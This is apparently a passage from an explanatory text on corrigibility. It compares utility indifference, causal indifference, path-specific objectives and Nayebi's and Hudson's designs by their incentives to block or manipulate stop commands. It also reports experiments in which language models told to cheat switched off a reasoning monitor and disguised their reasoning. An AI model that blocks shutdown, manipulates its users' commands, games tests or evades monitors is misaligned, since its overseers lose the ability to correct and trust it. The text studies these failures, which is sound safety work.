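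A stronger version of the reply uses Carey's two diagrams of a Q-learner. One shows the whole learning system, and the other shows only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate. If the chatbot that obeys but can only reverse commands is a Q-learner, its estimates at the early decision settle at 0.3 for leaving the user alone and 0.7 for manipulating them. The whole-system diagram contains the path M → H → O → reward, so it allows a control incentive over the command. The other diagram contains M → estimate and puts the command on a separate branch, which rules out a control incentive.

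The chatbot manipulates users in both cases, because 0.7 is more than 0.3. The second diagram represents the effect on the command as a side effect, but the estimate for manipulation is 0.7 only because manipulated users said "continue" in the past.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with actor–critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to score them. The actor's objective is a good score, and the critic's is to predict the reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state of the world, although it does not meet the single-agent definition of a control incentive. They suggest that analyzing a single decision is safe when no other mechanism adapts to the change under consideration.

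This condition favours the first diagram for a Q-learner that is still learning. If users become immune to manipulation, the estimate for manipulating them falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the chatbot no longer has a reason to do it. The second diagram leaves out how the estimates adapt to the way the command works. If the designers freeze the estimates after training, the second diagram correctly describes the finished machine. The chatbot would then go on trying to manipulate users even after this stopped working, because the frozen estimates still favour the action that used to change the command. The absence of a control incentive should therefore give a designer little reassurance.

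Armstrong and Gorman raised a related objection to the concept of a control incentive. In response, it was renamed the "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from influence as a side effect. Armstrong thought the danger went further, because if a variable the agent influences as a side effect shares information with what the agent does pursue, the agent can learn to behave as though it were manipulating that variable on purpose. This applies to the Q-learner, whose estimates carry information about the commands that followed each action.

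The choice of learning algorithm can matter, however. *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified* compares Q-learning with SARSA, another method for learning the values of actions. Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the best action available in the next situation, while SARSA uses the action that the policy actually takes next. Suppose that after "stop" an overseer nearly always replaces the chatbot's decision to continue with a shutdown, but fails often enough for the chatbot to learn that continuing would score 1. Q-learning values the situation after "stop" at 1, the same as after "continue". SARSA, if it records the action that the overseer imposed, values the situation after "stop" at close to 0. With the same reward and overseer, only the SARSA chatbot learns to prefer early actions that keep users from saying "stop".

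## Objectives designed to keep the response and remove the control incentive

Several researchers have designed objectives under which an agent should respond to a command but gains nothing by changing it. The designs can be compared using an example in which an agent scores 10 for finishing a task. If the user says "stop", the agent scores 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. The user says "stop" with probability 0.5, unless the agent has blocked the command beforehand, which lowers its score by 1.

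An agent that leaves the command alone obeys it and scores 5.5 on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). An agent that blocks the command always finishes the task and scores 9. The unmodified agent therefore blocks a command that it would have obeyed, as agents that respond to commands tend to do.

A good design would make the agent respond to the command and remove anything the agent could gain by changing the command. Two further questions are whether the agent keeps the command channel working and whether it gives the human the information needed to use it.

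### Utility indifference

The oldest of these designs is utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. It pays the agent for what it loses when "stop" arrives. Carey and Everitt write the payment as

f = E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0],

where R_N is the agent's normal utility and R_S is the utility it receives after a stop command. In the example, f = 10 − 1 = 9. The agent receives the 9 whenever "stop" arrives, whether or not it obeys. Shutting down is then worth 10 and carrying on is worth 9, so it still obeys. Leaving the command alone is also worth 10, compared with 9 for blocking it, so the agent no longer blocks.

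The payment has to be about the right size. If it were 12, a stop command would be worth 13. If provoking that command lowered the agent's score by 1, the agent would score 12 by provoking it and only 11.5 by not interfering. If the payment is 9 + e, not interfering is worth 10 + e/2, provoking "stop" is worth 9 + e and blocking it is worth 9. The agent leaves the command alone only if e is between −2 and 2. If interference lowered the score by 0.01 instead of 1, the payment would have to be correct to within 0.02. This is a serious weakness for an agent that talks to its user all day, because it can influence the user with almost no loss of score.

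The payment also has to change with the agent's early decisions. Suppose the agent can prepare for shutdown, for example by saving its work, which lowers its score by 0.2 but raises the value of stopping from 1 to 3. If the payment stayed at 9, an agent that had prepared would score 2 more after "stop" than after "continue", and would accept a loss of up to 1 to provoke "stop". Recalculating the payment removes this incentive, but it also removes the reason to prepare, because the agent then scores 9.8 after either command, less than the 10 it scores without preparing.

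The agent makes its early decision as if "stop" could not arrive, a general result that Carey and Everitt take from Soares and colleagues. It maximises E[R_N | H = 1], so it ignores everything that matters only after a stop command. For example, it will not maintain equipment that only a shutdown would use, and it will build a helper that ignores stop commands if the helper raises the task's value to 10.1.

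The formula conditions on the command instead of setting it by intervention, so the agent can still have a reason to influence the command. Suppose the task yields a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the user's command is independent of which case occurs. The agent expects 9. By giving up 0.5 of reward, it could make the user say "stop" in exactly the bad cases. The average reward after "continue" would then be 10, so the agent would score 9.5. It gains by making "continue" evidence that the task will go well. It might do this by honestly reporting a flaw, but it would gain as much by provoking a needless "stop" whenever it was unlucky.

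### Causal indifference

Causal indifference closes this gap by scoring early decisions with the command set from outside. The agent maximises

q E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + (1 − q) E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where q is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Carey and Everitt give the two terms equal weight. The agent plans for both commands, but nothing it does can change how much each one counts. With q = 0.5, the early decisions in the example score as follows.

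| Early decision | Unmodified | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the command alone | 5.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Block the command | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Prepare for shutdown | 6.3 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Build a helper that ignores "stop" | 5.05 | 10.1 | 5.05 |

Blocking scores 4.5 under causal indifference because it lowers the score by 1 and the calculation still gives a stop command half the weight. The agent prepares for shutdown and does not build the helper, since the helper would carry on after "stop" and reduce the score in that case from 1 to 0. Preparation adds 2(1 − q) to the score and subtracts 0.2, so the agent prepares only if the weight q is below 0.9. As q approaches 1, the agent becomes as careless about shutdown as one with utility indifference.

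Carey and Everitt's results show the same difference. Both designs assume that an indifferent agent will leave its user vigilant, meaning ready to say "stop" whenever continuing would be worse. Utility indifference also requires that the agent be able to obey no matter what it did earlier, and it still guarantees obedience only to stop commands that actually occur. Causal indifference instead requires only that some obedient policy exist. With a large enough penalty for ignoring "stop", it produces an agent that would also obey a stop command that nobody currently gives.

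The agent protects only part of the command channel, though. Its score depends on everything that happens after the command is set, so it maintains the connection from the command to the shutdown. The score does not depend on how the user's wish becomes a command. If the wire between the user's button and the agent breaks, the agent gains nothing by spending 0.1 to repair it. It also gains nothing by spending 0.1 to explain a flaw in the plan.

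Jessica Taylor describes two worse problems in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). She imagines a hidden mechanism that very rarely jams the button or presses it on its own. The agent cares only about those rare cases, in which pressing the button or preventing a press has no effect. It therefore has no reason to do either, but it also acts as if the button were unrelated to what people want.

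This leads it to accept bad bets. Suppose half of all users reach for the button, and the button always works. A bookmaker offers the agent a bet in which it wins 3 if the user's movement and the command disagree and loses 2 if they agree. The agent treats the two as independent and expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, but it loses 2 every time.

Taylor's other problem, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. People whose stop button fails will try to stop the agent in some other way. In the example, half of the users want to stop. When the calculation sets their command to "continue", they cut the power and the task is worth 0, which lowers the average after "continue" from 10 to 5. The agent's score is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. If it could prevent the power cut by giving up 1 point under either command, it would score 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5. The agent therefore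 has an incentive to prevent the power cut, even though nobody would need that backup as long as the button worked. Taylor doubted that telling people not to use the backup was realistic, and was unsure whether any version of indifference avoids both problems.

Replacing the fixed weight with the real probability of a command creates other difficulties. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Taylor formalised a version of this approach based on an idea of Chris Olah's. The agent judges each action with the probability of a button press held fixed, but that probability has to match what the agent does. In her example, the agent can make ten paperclips, which leads people to press the button, or it can shut down at once. It scores 10 for making the paperclips if nobody presses the button and 10 for shutting down if somebody does. If the probability of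 a press is p, the two actions seem to be worth 10(1 − p) and 10p. These are equal at p = 0.5, so the optimal agent chooses between them at random.

This agent has no reason to press the button or destroy it, since Taylor's payoffs for those actions are 2.5 and 4.5, compared with 5 for the others. But its actual score is always 0, because the button is pressed whenever it makes paperclips and never when it shuts down. In a version with ten steps, some optimal policies keep making paperclips after the button press, so they also fail to respond to the command. Taylor could not find a stable rule that prevented this.

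A reader's comment on that post asked for an agent that reacts to signs of a coming shutdown without trying to influence it. Causal indifference with a fixed weight does not produce such an agent. Suppose more thorough preparation has a penalty of 2 and raises the value of stopping by 3. At q = 0.5, the average benefit is only 1.5, so the agent skips the extra preparation. If an alarm then shows that "stop" is certain to come, the extra preparation would gain 1, but the agent still skips it, because the command is set by intervention and the alarm doesn't change q.

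### Path-specific objectives

Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, which ignores the path from the early decision to the command. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops the general method for "delicate" variables. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. The paper's examples include political beliefs, the market price of an asset and the physical device that implements the agent's reward.

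The calculation resembles the two-pass method for path-specific fairness. The designers first work out the values Z that the delicate variables would take if the agent chose a default action ā. They then score each candidate action a with the delicate variables held at those values:

U_{Z_ā, a}.

The delicate variables can still affect the score, but the agent's action can no longer affect it through them. The altered model has no directed path from the action to Z, so it admits no control incentive on Z.

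If the recommender from the discussion of control incentives has apolitical posts as its default, the user's opinions stay moderate in the calculation, so apolitical posts score 0.5 and political posts score 0.4. The system shows apolitical posts and no longer gains by polarising anyone. But this result depends on the default. If political posts were the default, the user's opinions would be polarised in the calculation, and political posts would score 0.7 and apolitical posts 0.3.

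Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the values of Z. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designers trust. A simpler one is to forecast how the variable usually changes, and the simplest is to freeze it at its present value. In each case, the values must not depend on the action being scored, because that would restore the control incentive. Many earlier proposals are versions of this method, including Taylor's rule for ignoring a channel and a plan to reward a recommender according to a frozen model of its user's preferences.

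Their first experiment illustrates how an agent can respond to a variable without trying to change it. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route scores 1 and the short route scores 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and scores 10. An agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long route. If this agent acts at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short route because the path is clear, which raises its average score to 1.43.

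These objectives do not protect a delicate variable from side effects. They leave out the action's effect on Z, so the agent has no reason to cause or avoid that effect. In the earlier variant where moderate users click on political posts with probability 0.9, the recommender would still show those posts and polarise its users. Or suppose a faster way of working adds 0.5 to the agent's score after either command, but distracts the user so much that they never say "stop". The agent works this way under both kinds of indifference, even though it gains nothing from the user's silence.

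Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require delicate variables to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. Their second experiment shows what happens without stability. They trained neural networks to recommend articles to simulated users, who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

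A counterexample can show that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that one is stable. It seems doubtful that commands are stable, because people's instructions depend on their mood, their attention and what they have just read, and an assistant affects all of these in its ordinary work. The calculation is also hard to check, because experiments cannot in general identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step. Designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions about the counterfactuals.

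### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi takes a different approach and rewards the agent directly for corrigible behaviour. His model is a version of the off-switch game in which the agent can also send the human a message. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅:

1. *Deference.* +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. *Access to the switch.* A penalty for any change in the expected probability that the off switch works.
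3. *Truthfulness.* +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact.* A penalty between 0 and 1 for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. *The task.* Ordinary usefulness, which lies between −B and B.

The weights decrease down the list and must also satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅, where c is the smallest impact penalty above zero.

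If B = 10 and c = 0.5, for example, the weights 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 are large enough. Nayebi proved that with large enough weights, every optimal policy waits for permission, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and has no avoidable impact. Among the policies that do all this, the optimal ones are those that do best at the task.

The proof improves any other policy step by step. If a policy sometimes acts without permission, making it wait in those cases raises the deference term by 2α₁ and lowers the other terms by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, which is less than 2α₁ by the first condition. With the weights above, the gain is at least 146 − 145 = 1. The same argument shows that the policy improves when lies are replaced with true statements, and then when high-impact messages are replaced with messages that have no impact.

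That last replacement assumes the agent can always find a true message with zero impact. This is questionable if the task itself changes the world once the human approves it.

Nayebi's theorem ensures that the agent lets the human decide. Once the agent has waited, the rules of the game carry out the human's decision, much as a switch that cuts the power works regardless of what the machine does. The theorem therefore does not require a response incentive on the command.

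The design also does not remove the control incentive entirely. In the last step of the proof, the agent chooses the true message with the best expected result for its task, given how the human is likely to reply. If approval is worth 10 to it and "stop" is worth 1, it will prefer true statements that encourage approval. It can withhold the rest without losing truthfulness score, since a silent agent also receives +1. The impact term may limit this selective honesty, depending on which other goals the designers include. Even so, the design rules out lies and damage to the switch, the forms of influence that people would most want to prevent.

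Nayebi also considers agents that have learned their objectives imperfectly. In a single round, the probability of a violation is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and C is smaller when the weights leave wider margins. With the weights above, C is about 3, so if ε is 0.01, the probability of a violation is at most about 3%.

The extension to many rounds is much weaker. A violation now could bring rewards later, so the margins must exceed

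ε₀ = 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 at best. His own conditions imply a stricter limit. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while the ranking and the first condition make the first four weights add up to more than 4.5α₄. The margin can therefore exceed ε₀ only if 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 0.1. An agent this impatient values a reward one round away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

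The bound on violations also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each round. At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by more than a billion. The accompanying guarantee of benefit to the human holds despite errors only if the task's worst expected value in a round exceeds B, the highest value possible in any round, which is impossible. The single-round theorem is therefore the reliable part of the proposal.

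In Nayebi's framework, any agent that an agent creates inherits the same five objectives by definition. Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, for instance after an attacker has altered it, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* starts from almost any goal and constructs a corrigible version of it. The commands are updates, which change the agent's goal or shut it down. The construction has four parts:

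- Every action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives while the agent carries it out. Refusing costs nothing.
- For each action, the agent predicts how much it would achieve in the long run under its original goal if it refused updates.
- It receives this prediction as its reward, even if it chooses to accept updates. Accepting earns a small bonus, δ.
- The agent receives the reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and it cares about no later rewards.

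In the running example, suppose the original goal is only to complete the task, so finishing is worth 10 even if somebody has said "stop". Shutting down is still worth 1. With δ = 0.1, the agent's options have the following values.

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the command alone and refuse it | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the command alone and accept it | 5.5 | 10.1 |
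| Block the command and refuse it | 9 | 9 |
| Block the command and accept it | 9 | 9.1 |

An agent that can refuse a command without penalty has no reason to incur the penalty of 1 for blocking it. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. An agent that had to accept every update but kept its original goal would choose between the second and fourth rows of the original column, and would block the command.

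Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that guaranteeing the goal's survival through updates would not change which actions are best. Until someone requests an update, the agent also performs as well on the original goal as it would without the transformation. The theorem requires that the original goal place no value on its own survival, and that an action have the same effects whichever goal motivates it.

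As in Nayebi's game, the agent chooses before the command arrives, and the command then takes effect without a further decision. The predictions assume that the agent refuses, so it plans as if "stop" would never work, a flaw shared with utility indifference. Preparing for shutdown scores 9.8 plus the bonus, less than leaving things as they are, so the agent doesn't prepare. An extension discourages it from building helpers that ignore commands. The extension penalises every listed action known to create such helpers, so someone has to draw up the list.

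The incentive to leave the command alone is also only as strong as the loss of reward from interfering. If blocking the command lost the agent nothing, it would score the same 10.1 as leaving the command alone. If blocking gained the agent 0.2, it would score 10.3, and the agent would block the command as a side effect. Hudson acknowledges the problem of interference that loses no reward, and advises building update channels so that disrupting them loses the agent at least a little.

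Training also poses a practical problem, because the agent needs some experience of refusing updates to predict what would happen if it refused them. Hudson suggests that, during training, a choice to accept an update could take effect only some of the time. Designers would need a setting in which the resulting refusals do no harm.

### Informing the human

None of these designs gives the agent a reason to explain its plans to the user. In the running example, an explanation that carries a penalty of 0.1 and helps the user give the right command lowers the agent's score under both kinds of indifference and under Hudson's transformed goal. Nayebi's agent may explain, but only when doing so helps with the task or reduces its impact. Hudson answers that designers can include a duty to inform people in the original goal. That would work if they could specify what people need to know, but specifying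 that is much of the original problem.

Rewarding the agent for the quality of the user's commands would give it a reason to explain, but would also restore a control incentive over those commands. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that allows this kind of influence. It maximises an ordinary objective but considers only policies that are obedient, keep the human vigilant and make shutdown harmless on average. If any such policy exists, the algorithm finds one that is safe by their definition. The proof is immediate because the constraints restate the definition. Applying them requires knowing what is good for the human.

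### What trained agents do

All these results describe optimal policies, but training may produce policies that are far from optimal. The learning algorithm also matters, as Langlois and Everitt's 2021 comparison of Q-learning and SARSA showed.

In the running example, suppose finishing the task is worth 10 even after "stop", but an overseer nearly always imposes a shutdown. SARSA can then learn to block the command, which scores 9 instead of 5.5. Q-learning does not learn to block it, for the same reason as Hudson's agent, because it evaluates its early decision as if "stop" would not take effect. But the Q-learner never learns to stop by itself and relies on the overseer to shut it down.

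Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in a grid world. To reach a goal worth 32, an agent had to cross two tiles, each of which triggered a shutdown signal 90% of the time. One tile represented an authorised channel and the other an unauthorised one, and the agent could disable either by pressing a button. The intended behaviour was to disable only the unauthorised tile. Hudson trained 64 networks for each of five designs. When the authorised channel was active, the networks with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% or 92% of tests, depending on whether the unauthorised tile was also active. These rates are close to the 90% signal rate, whereas no other design reached 10%.

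Networks that had no option to refuse behaved roughly as the structural argument predicts. They disabled the authorised channel in 63% to 80% of tests, and almost none of them ever accepted a shutdown.

In another design in the same experiment, networks received 128 for accepting a shutdown, four times the value of the goal. An optimal agent would have kept returning to the tile until a shutdown signal arrived, and would have accepted every signal. An analyst relying on the optimal policy would therefore have expected the trained networks to err by seeking shutdown, but they accepted it in only 9% of tests and otherwise headed for the goal. All the networks had first practised routes on which they refused shutdown, and 1,024 further episodes were probably too few to change this behaviour.

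A second grid world gave agents points for picking fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid the fruit that triggered them. In the version with the most fruit, they picked an average of 0.33 of these unripe fruit in 32 steps, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents, which refused the updates. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95% to 98% of runs. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so almost as often when fruit was plentiful (96%), but in only 74% of runs when it was scarce.

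Hudson's third experiment used language models and tested instructions instead of training. Three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, each received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. The prompt told them to pass the tests by cheating and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected this. When they could also switch the monitor off, they did so in 73% of cases on average, from 33% for GPT-OSS-120B to 100% for GLM-5-Turbo. A prompt that described the transformed goal reduced the average to 1%. The share of cheating runs in which the models tried to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, although nearly all of those attempts had come from Kimi-K2.5.

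The prompt told the models to avoid being caught, so the 73% does not measure how they normally behave. The fall to 1% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but without actually disabling it. A model could leave the monitor on just by obeying the last part. The fall in disguised reasoning is better evidence for the transformation, since the prompt removed the reason for disguise without forbidding it. Hudson did not test a prompt that kept the original goal and prohibited switching off the monitor, which would have shown how much the transformed goal added to a plain instruction.
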